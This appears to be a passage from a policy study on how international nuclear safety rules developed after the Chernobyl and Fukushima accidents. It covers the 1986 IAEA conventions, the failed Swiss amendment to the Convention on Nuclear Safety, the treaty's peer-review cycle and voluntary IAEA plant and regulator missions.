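The Board had told the drafters to take account of two sets of IAEA guidelines (IAEA Bulletin, 1986): the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and the *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The treaties overlap extensively with these guidelines, in places even in their wording.

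| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on states that join |
| When to notify | A release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same words |
| What to report | Site, nature of the accident, release, weather, protective measures | The same items, with more detail on the release |
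| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Command of foreign teams | Host state in overall control, team leader in charge of the team | The same |
| Cost of help | Host state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Helper may waive payment, and must consider the needs of developing countries |
| Joint emergency planning | Shared plans, joint exercises, matching planning zones | States "may consider" separate agreements |

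This is good evidence by the accumulation test, because the 1986 rules extended earlier ones and gave them legal force. The last row is an exception. The drafters required states to notify their neighbors of an accident but left joint preparation optional. Iran proposed listing advance emergency planning among the subjects for separate agreements, but withdrew the proposal after the American delegate objected.

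It is much less clear whether an earlier accident produced the guidelines. They came out of a resolution that the Board passed in February 1982, three years after Three Mile Island, and the experts who followed it up worried mainly about reactors near borders and neighbors without nuclear expertise. GAO (1985) reports that in a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 article in the IAEA's magazine, traces the idea of such help back to an assistance plan of 1959, followed by an agreement with the Nordic countries in 1963 and model treaties that the agency circulated in 1967. The reforms after Chernobyl turned a quarter-century of routine committee work into law, rather than building on reforms from an earlier accident.

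### Why it went so fast

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares the five months with the nine years that states spent negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the 14 months that a deliberately fast process needed for the treaty banning land mines. It gives much of the credit to the IAEA, which was ready to draft treaties and was trusted to some extent by both Cold War blocs. Without the agency, governments would first have had to argue about who should host the talks. This explanation of the speed is persuasive, even though the Law of the Sea was a far bigger undertaking. But it is incomplete, because the agency had been circulating model agreements since 1967 without getting a general treaty.

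The fallout gave governments across Europe the missing motive for a treaty. They had contaminated milk and vegetables to deal with, and voters were asking why nobody had warned them. Three Mile Island had given foreign governments no such grievance and led to no treaty, which is consistent with this explanation, though two cases can't establish much.

Soviet behavior helped the treaties in two ways. The silence in April showed why a duty to notify was needed, and from May onward the Soviet Union cooperated, though it had more reason than any other state to obstruct the talks. Its experts impressed the August meeting with their frankness but left out the flaw in the control rods. Their account came too late to affect the drafting, which had finished ten days before the meeting began. The drafters could write both treaties without knowing why the reactor had exploded, because the treaties deal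 only with what governments do after an accident.

This suggests that the treaties' light demands mattered more than is usually recognized. A government that joined had to keep a contact point open, list some experts and promise to report an accident that its neighbors' instruments would probably detect anyway. According to a UK government note from 1986, the request for the agency's expanded work was $2 million on top of an existing $6 million, and about 15 new professional posts. Where a proposal would have constrained a powerful state, as with weapons, the drafters removed it or made it voluntary. The draft closing statement, in the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), reaffirmed that each country "is itself responsible" for the safety of its own nuclear facilities. No government agreed in 1986 to change a reactor or hand one over. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves,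 the Convention on Nuclear Safety, did not follow until 1994.

### Reactors that changed, closed or carried on

The Soviet Union began modifying its remaining RBMKs soon after the accident. Operators reduced the void coefficient by adding fixed neutron absorbers and switching to more highly enriched fuel. Engineers altered the control rods and made them drop faster, and bypassing the emergency protection system now required two keys. INSAG-7 lists these measures largely on the basis of Soviet accounts, but they address what went wrong. They are also the clearest example of gradual tightening in the Chernobyl case, and the Soviet government adopted them without any treaty requiring it to.

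Reactor operators organized themselves more slowly than governments had. Company leaders from East and West met in Paris in 1987 and founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989. They adopted INPO's peer review visits and confidential reports, which is the clearest link between the responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They also shared the motive of INPO's founders, since the explosion had damaged the reputation of reactors with designs very different from the RBMK. But INPO had the backing of a single strong regulator, while WANO had to deal with dozens of regulators, some of them weak. In its early years, WANO reviewed a plant only if the operator asked.

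Western governments began paying for improvements to Soviet-designed reactors after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1992 the G7 agreed on an aid program, and the following year donors set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. They wanted the money to keep the oldest reactors safe for a short time and then help close them. But the recipients needed the electricity. Bulgaria took a grant in 1993 on terms that pointed to closing its four oldest reactors within about five years, yet it was still running all four in 2001.

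Membership of the European Union was a much stronger inducement. To join, Lithuania agreed to close both RBMKs at Ignalina, Slovakia to close two early pressurized-water reactors at Bohunice, and Bulgaria to close the same four at Kozloduy. All eight shut between 2002 and 2009. Slovakia and Bulgaria had both spent heavily on upgrades, and Bulgaria argued that the two newer units of its four were by then safe enough to keep. In a Lithuanian referendum in 2008, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep Ignalina open longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count, and the last reactor closed on schedule at the end of 2009. The EU asked for the closures because of the accident, but the governments gave up working reactors, more than fifteen years after it, because they badly wanted to join.

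Chernobyl went on producing electricity after the accident. Units 1 and 2 were running again by the end of 1986, and Unit 3, which shared a building with the destroyed reactor, restarted in December 1987. Ukraine's parliament voted in 1990 to close the plant but reversed itself in 1993, when the newly independent country was short of energy. Unit 2 closed for good after a turbine hall fire in 1991, and Unit 1 closed in 1996. Unit 3 ran until December 2000, when Ukraine shut it under an agreement with the G7 and the EU that included financial help.

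Russia received no comparable offer and kept its RBMKs. One of them, the third unit at Smolensk, first supplied electricity in 1990, almost four years after the accident. A Russian state company owns all the modified RBMKs that still operate there and at the Leningrad and Kursk plants. Some have licenses that run well beyond the 30 years their designers planned for.

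## Case history: Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the Pacific coast about 220 kilometers northeast of Tokyo, belonged to a private utility, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It had six boiling water reactors, an American type in which water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. Unlike the RBMK, they were not prone to power surges, and each had a containment, though a fairly small one. Japan had also joined the main international arrangements that grew out of the earlier accidents. Its utilities belonged to WANO, and it was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), the 1994 treaty under which states report on the safety of their reactors and question one another's reports.

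### From blackout to meltdown

At 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and their control rods went in as designed. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started to power the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 meters high swept over the site, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above sea level. It wrecked the seawater pumps and flooded the basements that held most of the generators and switchboards. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which left the operators without lights or working instruments, so they took batteries out of cars to get readings.

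Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once, and its fuel was melting by that evening. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept running for about a day and a half at Unit 3 and nearly three days at Unit 2. Crews tried to replace them with fire engines, but a fire engine cannot push water into a reactor at high pressure, and the valves needed to release the pressure had lost power. By March 15 all three cores had melted.

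As at Three Mile Island, the hot cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen. Nitrogen inside the containments kept the hydrogen from burning there, but it leaked into the upper floors of the outer buildings, where it mixed with ordinary air. Unit 1's building exploded on March 12 and Unit 3's on March 14. Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, but hydrogen had reached its building through a vent pipe shared with Unit 3, and the building exploded on March 15. The explosions tore up hoses and cables that crews had just laid to save the neighboring reactors. One air-cooled generator survived at Unit 6 and was enough to save Units 5 and 6.

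Japanese regulators first rated the accident 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, then 5. A month after the tsunami they raised it to 7, the same rating as Chernobyl, although they estimated that it had released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and many still could not return in 2015. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

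### Warnings about the sea

TEPCO had assumed that no tsunami at the site would exceed about 6 meters. In 2002 a government panel on earthquakes warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off northeastern Japan, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach as high as 15.7 meters at the plant. Managers asked a professional society to study the question further and did not build any new defenses. At a regulatory meeting in 2009, a seismologist brought up the tsunami of the year 869, which had reached far inland. TEPCO gave the regulator its 2008 estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

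In December 1999, a storm had already driven water over the defenses at Le Blayais, a French nuclear plant near Bordeaux, and disabled some safety equipment without causing a radioactive release. Blandford and May note that people called both this flood and the Fukushima tsunami once-in-a-thousand-years events, and they think the phrase is misleading. If 200 sites each faced such a flood once in a thousand years, one would happen somewhere about every five years.

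Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it found the 2002 forecast too unreliable to have obliged them to stop the plant. Still, a higher site was possible. Another utility had built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicenter, almost 15 meters above the sea, and the reactors there shut down safely.

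### The regulator and the industry

Japan's parliament set up its own ten-member commission, which reported in July 2012 after 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission went further and wrote of collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

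Its most telling evidence concerned blackouts. In the early 1990s, a second government safety body considered requiring plants to withstand a long loss of all power, and asked the utilities to help write the justification for not requiring it. After September 11, 2001, American regulators made plants keep portable equipment for coping with large fires and explosions. They briefed NISA about this, but NISA did not tell Japanese operators.

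The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, told English-speaking readers that the disaster was "Made in Japan", which gave regulators elsewhere an excuse to treat its causes as specific to Japan. Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who then headed the IAEA, was more careful in his foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). He blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable, but added that some contributing factors were not unique to the country.

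Fukushima is the hardest of the three accidents to fit into a regulatory ratchet, because the institutions created after Chernobyl had years to find these faults. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an independent regulator and proper assessment of a plant's site. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) points out that Japan's 2010 national report asserted that the country had implemented the convention. An IAEA team that reviewed NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, in 2007 judged it independent in practice, though the team asked for a clearer division of roles between NISA and the country's other nuclear safety body.

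Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had taught the industry mostly about operators, training and reactor design, so a reviewer working from those lessons might not have thought to ask about the height of a seawall. This is only a partial excuse, because the need for an independent regulator was well known by then, and Japan's regulator was not independent. Japan also decided in 1992 to leave precautions against a core melting to the utilities' voluntary efforts, at a time when several European countries were having filtered vents installed. Japan formally had the accumulated rules and institutions, but they changed too little at the plant.

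### What governments did at home

Japan's reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and local and national leaders would not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, for the first time since 1970. Parliament took well over a year to replace NISA, a delay that Blandford and May blame on bickering between the ruling and opposition parties. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Its July 2013 standards covered tsunamis, long blackouts and core melting, and for the first time the law let the regulator impose new standards on existing plants. Reactors had to meet the standards before they could restart, and the first restarted in August 2015.

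In 2012 the Japanese state paid TEPCO a trillion yen for just over half of its voting rights. This rescued a company that could not have paid its victims, whose compensation had reached about 4.8 trillion yen by March 2015. It did not put any reactor under international control.

European Union governments agreed within two weeks of the accident to "stress tests" of their nuclear plants. Operators calculated how far an earthquake or flood could exceed what the plant was built for before the fuel melted, and how long they would have to act if power and cooling failed. National regulators checked the calculations, and then teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The European Commission concluded in October 2012 that nearly every plant needed improvements, which it expected to cost between €10 billion and €25 billion. At four reactors, operators would have had less than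 an hour to restore cooling after a complete loss of power.

The tests were voluntary, but they led to binding law. In July 2014, the EU amended its first nuclear safety directive, from 2009. The amended directive requires member states to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid releases so early that there is no time to protect people nearby, or so large that protective measures cannot be confined to a limited area or period. The amendment also strengthened the independence of regulators and made peer reviews on chosen technical topics compulsory every six years.

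France required more of its existing plants than most countries did. In 2012 its regulator, ASN, told the state-controlled utility EDF to give each reactor a "hardened core". This is a small set of equipment, including an extra diesel generator and a source of water, that must keep working after an earthquake or flood much worse than the rest of the plant can survive. EDF also formed a rapid-action force to bring people and equipment to an accident site within 24 hours.

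In the United States, an NRC task force made twelve recommendations in July 2011. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders. Every plant had to have portable pumps, generators and other backup equipment that could keep the fuel cool through a long blackout affecting all its reactors at once. Plants with containments like those at Fukushima had to install reliable vents, and all plants needed better gauges for their spent fuel pools. The NRC normally has to show that the benefits of a new requirement for existing plants justify its cost. It avoided that test for the backup equipment and the vents by ruling that they were necessary for adequate protection of the public. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, with spare equipment for any plant in the country.

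The backup order extended the requirements imposed after September 11, so American rules did accumulate in this case, although a terrorist attack prompted the earlier step. The commissioners did not adopt the task force's first recommendation, which was to replace a "patchwork" of requirements with a systematic framework for very unlikely accidents. The permanent rule they issued in 2019 was narrower than the one their staff had proposed.

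Germany had the strongest response. Its government shut the oldest reactors within days, and in the summer of 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, though the last three stayed open until April 2023. People usually attribute too much of this to the accident, because an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the tsunami, and it reversed that decision afterward. In Kingdon's terms, the accident opened a policy window for a proposal that already existed.

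World Nuclear News' *Rewriting the nuclear safety rulebook* reports that Mike Weightman, the UK's chief nuclear inspector, told a conference in December 2012 that national responses to Fukushima had "largely converged on the same conclusions". But in the World Energy Council's *Prospects low for international nuclear safety standards*, WANO chairman Jacques Regaldo recalls that each state ran its inspections by its own rules and that "everyone used different criteria". Both accounts can be right, because most countries bought more pumps and generators but held their older plants to different standards. That difference soon divided them in Vienna.

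### From random reviews to a voluntary plan

Amano put his proposals to ministers in Vienna in June 2011. He wanted every country with nuclear power to test its plants against extreme natural hazards within 12 to 18 months, and he wanted outsiders to check the results. The IAEA could not review all 440 or so of the world's reactors in a few years, so he suggested reviewing about one plant in ten, chosen at random, over three years. Operators who knew any plant might be chosen would have a reason to keep all of them in order. The review teams' reports would go to every member state, and follow-up missions would check whether anyone had acted on them.

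Amano designed the scheme to work without a treaty. Governments would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants. That would still have been a considerable change, since the IAEA reviews a plant's safety only when a government invites it.

*UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, a Reuters report carried by Eco-Business in late August, describes how the IAEA abandoned the idea over the summer. The agency first dropped the one-in-ten target and the random selection. The next draft still had countries "commit" to inviting peer reviews periodically, but in the third they were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them. The drafters also deleted a sentence that called the plan a significant step forward.

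The United States, India, China and Pakistan resisted compulsory outside inspections. Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, insisted on "the central role of national regulators and plant operators" (Eco-Business, *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed. Some countries that had wanted stricter controls called the IAEA's safety plan timid (Lynch, 2011, *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests*). The French environment minister, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, complained that governments treated nuclear weapons as an international issue but reactor safety as a national one, though Chernobyl had shown that accidents cross borders (Eco-Business, *France says world needs tougher nuclear safety measures*).

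Despite criticism, all 35 members of the IAEA's board supported the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on September 13, as Kimball (2011) reports in *'Too weak'*, and the full membership endorsed it nine days later. The plan called on each country with nuclear plants to host, within three years, at least one review of how a plant is run. In a speech in May 2013, more than halfway through that period, Amano said that requests for these reviews "do not appear to have increased" since the accident, as Dalton (2013) reports in *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*. The IAEA revised some safety standards and strengthened its review program, but by then encouragement had achieved very little on the point Amano had cared about most.

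### The Swiss amendment

Soon after the accident, Switzerland and Russia proposed making IAEA reviews and standards compulsory, and both suggested changes to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) at a special meeting in August 2012. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a single new paragraph on the design and construction of plants. The IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) gives the text, which would require countries to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one occurred, avoiding releases that cause long-term contamination beyond the site. The proposal's second sentence, which caused most of the disagreement, applied the same aims to existing plants "in order to identify and implement appropriate safety improvements".

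Most of the parties were broadly positive about Switzerland's proposal for stricter nuclear plant safety provisions when they met in April 2014, according to *Switzerland is lobbying to introduce stricter safety provisions for nuclear power plants* (2014) by ENSI, the Swiss regulator. Two-thirds of those voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal within a year. Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the United States lobbied against it and that Russia and Canada also signaled opposition. According to Swissinfo, American and Russian diplomats worked together on this while their governments were at odds over Ukraine.

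Russia and Canada had thus both changed position, since Russia had wanted compulsory reviews in 2011 and Canada had found the Action Plan too weak. A country's general attitude to international rules was evidently a poor guide to how it would treat a rule that might require rebuilding its own reactors.

Hibbs reports that countries with older reactors objected because they expected to have to shut some of them, since adding the features of new designs would be too expensive or physically impossible. European governments had for years made owners upgrade continually, which was affordable when utilities were monopolies that could pass on the cost. American utilities faced more competition, and their regulator preferred cheaper measures. Reactor manufacturers each feared wording that favored a competitor, because Westinghouse's newest design was meant to hold a molten core inside the reactor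 vessel, while the French and Russian designs caught it underneath.

The American government denied that money was the reason for its opposition. *US leads opposition to strengthening post Fukushima*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, quotes a letter in which NRC chair Allison Macfarlane told two critical senators that press reports to this effect were "not correct". Officials argued instead that their post-accident upgrades were adequate and that ratification would be a distraction. But Hibbs found American experts who acknowledged that compulsory major changes could close many older units, which makes cost hard to rule out as a reason.

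European support for the amendment weakened shortly before the conference. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* describes diplomats hurrying to draft a compromise that Washington and Moscow could accept. On February 9, 2015, the delegates concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment. Switzerland withdrew it, and the delegates adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day.

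| | Swiss proposal | EU directive, 2014 | Vienna Declaration, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Avoid releases causing long-term contamination off site | Avoid early releases and large releases | Avoid early releases and large releases; mitigate long-term contamination |
| Existing plants | Same aims apply; make "appropriate" improvements | Same aims guide "reasonably practicable" improvements | Regular assessments; make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
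| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify | Binding on EU members, with recourse to the EU's court | None; states report on what they have done |

The three texts are closer in content than you would expect from the argument over them. The EU's binding directive is hardly more demanding about existing plants than the Declaration, and European regulators have not read it as an order to close every older reactor. American fears about the word "appropriate" may therefore have been exaggerated. But an EU member can be taken to court for ignoring the directive, whereas ignoring the Declaration leads at most to difficult questions from other states.

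### Why the law was weaker than after Chernobyl

Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months, while Fukushima, rated at the same INES level, led to a declaration after almost four years. The comparison is a little unfair because governments wanted different things. The 1986 treaties on warning and assistance cost little to obey and required no changes to reactors, whereas the Swiss amendment could have cost the owners of old plants a great deal. The CNS is a closer match from the Chernobyl era, since it took eight years and also left out specific technical standards.

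The countries with the most to lose were also different. In 1986 the Soviet Union was under suspicion and had reason to look cooperative. After Fukushima the most important opponent was the United States, which had about a hundred reactors, most of them old, but was not the country where the accident happened. Japan's neighbors had less of the grievance that drove European governments in 1986, because the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. Japan had also reported its accident, so there was no scandal over secrecy for a new treaty to address.

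Fading concern may have made it easier for the United States, India and China to resist compulsory reviews, but it did not create their resistance. They were already resisting in the first summer, when the plant was still not under control. Some diplomats blamed the passage of time, and one told Reuters in August 2011 that people were less willing to act "as thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly". This sounds like desensitization, and a proposal made 33 months after an accident is surely harder to pass than one made within weeks.

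The accident helped bring one binding agreement into force. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which sets up an international fund for victims, was adopted in 1997, but too few countries with reactors had joined for it to take effect. Japan joined in January 2015, and the convention came into force that April. It deals with paying for accidents, not preventing them, and the minimum a country must make available before the fund contributes is tiny compared with TEPCO's bill.

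### The case for voluntary principles

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the Declaration as what was "achievable now", in a report by Nasralla (2015), *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Its principles took effect immediately. An amendment would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of 77. Hibbs gives a discouraging precedent: in 2005 states adopted an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and ten years later it was still not in force. (It finally took effect in 2016.)

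Even then, the Swiss amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, conceded that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive. If the largest nuclear countries had not ratified it, most of the world's reactors would have remained under the old text, and review meetings would have had to work with two versions of the treaty. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* adds that many governments could not have ratified the amendment for domestic reasons.

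This is a good argument that the amendment would have been slow, but a weaker one that the Declaration sped anything up, because most of the early improvements came from national decisions that preceded it, such as the NRC's orders and the European stress tests. The French regulator, ASN, seems to have had mixed views of the Declaration. In 2015 it regretted that the Declaration added nothing to states' legal obligations, but its *10 years after Fukushima* presents the Declaration as a step beyond the Action Plan.

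Germany's environment ministry welcomed the outcome but acknowledged its limits. Its *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted* notes that the Declaration obliged states for the first time to report on how they had put such principles into national rules, but that refitting a plant remained each state's sovereign decision. States submit those reports to the regular meetings of the CNS, the forum for which Japan had prepared its reassuring report in 2010.

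## Treaty texts: peer review and national ownership

In the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), the first treaty on the safety of reactors themselves, states mainly accepted a duty to report to one another and answer questions. Fear of nuclear weapons had earlier led governments to consider far stronger measures, including international ownership of uranium mines and of the plants that make bomb material. Reactor accidents never revived those proposals, and the reasons matter to any forecast that accidents will lead to pooled ownership.

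### A treaty meant to be easy to join

More than five years passed between the Chernobyl explosion and the decision to write a treaty on reactor safety. In September 1991 an international conference declared that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels", according to the IAEA's magazine. That month the agency's member states asked its staff to work out what a treaty might contain. *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a page on the German government's nuclear safety portal, credits Germany with the initiative. Experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994, and a conference of more than 80 countries adopted the text in Vienna on June 17, 1994. It took effect in October 1996. The 1986 conventions needed the consent of only three states to take effect, but this one needed 22, including at least 17 that had a reactor that had already run.

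After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments worried about its older reactors, many of them in countries with little money and new, weak regulators. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), written to seek Senate approval of the treaty, presents it as a way to encourage those governments to support their regulators. Detailed technical standards would have kept such countries out or put them in breach from the day they joined, so the drafters wrote what the preamble calls an "incentive Convention". A government could join with poor reactors, accept general principles, and make improvements while other members monitored its progress.

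Some Americans wanted a stronger treaty, and in March 1994 Senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution calling for a convention with "effective safety standards" for existing as well as new plants. NRC staff (1994), reporting this to their commissioners, described the American negotiating strategy since 1991 as accommodating other interests. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) says the draft was based on the premise that each country is responsible for regulating safety. It also points out that the draft left out military sites, such as a Russian reprocessing plant that had an accident in April 1993. In this respect the treaty is narrower than the 1986 notification convention, which also covers military reactors.

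The full text of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) is in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2017). Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system, inspections, tested emergency plans, and a regulator with enough authority and staff. The regulator must be effectively separate from any organization that promotes nuclear energy. Most of the technical articles oblige a government only to take "the appropriate steps" toward a goal, so the government decides what is appropriate.

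Article 6, on plants that already existed when a country joined, is the most demanding. The government must review them and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant can't be brought up to standard, the article says plans "should" be implemented to shut it down. The timing may take account of the country's energy needs and the economic effects. In its summary for senators, the State Department said a country "must" implement such plans, which is stronger than the treaty's wording. In practice, the country that owns the reactor also judges whether its upgrades are good enough. In 2010 Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type, and its regulators told GAO that all had been adequately improved.

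### One review cycle

The parties hold a review meeting every three years. The most recent, the tenth, took place in Vienna on April 13–24, 2026.

The parties began by dividing themselves into country groups in September 2024. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), which the parties have since revised, the countries with the most reactors go into separate groups and those with fewer are assigned by lot. The 2026 meeting had seven groups, each with a mix of large, small and non-nuclear countries. Each group has a chair, a coordinator who sorts the questions, and a rapporteur who drafts the findings, and none of them may serve in their own country's group.

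National reports were due on September 1, 2025. A country's regulator normally writes the report with help from the plant operators, following the treaty article by article. The report describes the country's laws, institutions and safety program, and what the country has done about problems raised in the previous review. Countries without reactors can submit a much shorter report.

The other parties then had until December 15 to post written questions on a restricted website, and the reporting countries had until March 16 to answer. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties asked 5,481 questions and received answers to all but 79. Thirty-three parties asked nothing, so the other 65 averaged about 84 questions each. Reports probably get their closest scrutiny at this stage, because specialists have months to read a report, while a country group has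 only a week for all its members.

At the meeting, each country presents its report to its group, answers the main written questions and takes new ones. The group then agrees on a country review report, which can contain four kinds of finding. A "good practice" is something new and proven that others could copy, and an "area of good performance" is a commendable achievement, even if others have already done the same. A "challenge" is a difficult problem or a weakness, and a "suggestion" is an improvement needed to carry out the treaty better. In 2026, Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, keeping enough technical expertise in the long run, according to ENSI (2026).

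The findings need the group's consensus, and the country under review is a full member of the group, so on paper it can block any criticism of itself. The country often names its own challenges first. It may be speaking frankly or choosing the least embarrassing ones, and outsiders cannot tell which because the discussions are confidential.

In the second week, the rapporteurs present their groups' findings to all the parties, who adopt a public summary report by consensus. The summary does not link safety concerns to named countries. In 2026 one party told the others that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The summary does not name the party, though a footnote gives the initials of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blames Russia's presence at the plant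 for preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating it.

National reports become public 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Twelve parties had already put theirs on the IAEA's website by the 2026 meeting.

### Reporting badly, or staying away

The treaty says each party "shall" report and "shall" attend, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. GAO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, written before the first review meeting, describes a system that relies on peer pressure. If two countries disagree about what the treaty requires, they must consult each other at a meeting, and the treaty provides no court or arbitrator if that fails.

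As of April 2026, 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) were parties to the convention. A fair number of them did less than they were supposed to under the treaty.

| Shortfall at the 2026 meeting | Parties |
|---|---|
| Did not attend | 11 |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 |
| Submitted no national report | 13 |
| Submitted the report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |

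The summary report names all of these countries. It is a little odd that a country can be publicly identified for missing a deadline but not for having a weak regulator. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety acknowledged, as the presidents of the previous meetings had, that poor participation makes the review less effective. The parties responded with encouragement and more training.

None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports are less serious than they look. It is more worrying that China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received. Iran has had a working power reactor at Bushehr since 2011 but is not a party to the treaty. Shortly before the reactor began operating, Russian officials told GAO that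 their help with Bushehr might depend on Iran joining.

The parties have also exceeded the treaty's limit of three years between review meetings. According to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, they canceled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and combined it with the next one in 2023. This left six years without a full review.

The country groups recorded 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions in 2026. They applied these categories inconsistently, despite new checklists meant to prevent this, so the totals are a poor measure of reactor safety worldwide. The parties asked for all of their next reports to cover five common problems: staffing, extreme weather, supply chains, emergency planning in wars and natural disasters, and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear safety work. They also reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration,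 based on national reports in which each country said it was following the declaration. The next meeting is in April 2029.

### Invited missions to plants and regulators

The CNS review does not include plant visits. The parties have said that judging individual installations is not their task, and that they have to rely on what each country tells them. A government can invite the IAEA to send an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to look inside a plant.

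The agency started this program in 1982 in response to Three Mile Island, and the first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea the following year. By May 2022 it had carried out 213 missions to 119 plants in 37 countries, according to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. A government has to ask 18 to 24 months ahead, name the plant, and agree with the agency on the subjects the team will cover. The host side also has to commit to paying for the visit, though some countries can draw on IAEA aid.

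The team has two or three IAEA staff and usually 10 to 13 outside experts, many of them from plants in other countries. They stay for three weeks and spend more than half the review period watching people work. They compare what they see with the IAEA's safety standards, check their facts with the plant's staff, and then write up recommendations, suggestions and good practices. About a year and a half later, a smaller team returns for a week to see what the plant has done in response.

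According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, only the agency, the utility and the national regulator receive the mission's report at first. This restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country wants it to continue. Many hosts put the report online, which makes OSART much more open than INPO, whose plant ratings stay private.

Some countries use the program much more than others. France had hosted 34 missions by 2022, while the United States, with many more reactors, had hosted nine and India one. Iran hosted one in 2018, although it had not joined the convention. According to the IAEA's brochure, countries requested missions more often after Fukushima, but the agency's director general had seen no increase by May 2013. The later rate of six to eight a year is only slightly above the program's long-run average of five or six.

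The equivalent for regulators is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A government invites a team of foreign experts, many of them regulators themselves, to compare its laws and its regulator's work with IAEA standards. By the end of 2009, the IAEA had carried out 44 of these missions in 26 countries, including earlier ones under other names. The reviews are otherwise voluntary, but EU law now requires member states to invite one at least once a decade. Britain had one in 2019. According to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*, a team returned in January 2024 and closed 19 of the 24 recommendations, leaving five open after more than four years. The government published its response.

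### Do the reviews change practice?

The most favorable figure comes from an IAEA analysis of 35 OSART follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018. Plants had resolved more than 95 percent of the findings or were making satisfactory progress on them. This is good evidence that managers take the findings seriously, since they could ignore them without legal consequence. It is much weaker evidence that the plants became safer, because the figure combines finished and unfinished work and the plants had volunteered for both the mission and the follow-up visit. Managers who invite criticism are likely to be more willing to act on it, so showing that the missions had an effect would require a comparison with similar plants that had no visit.

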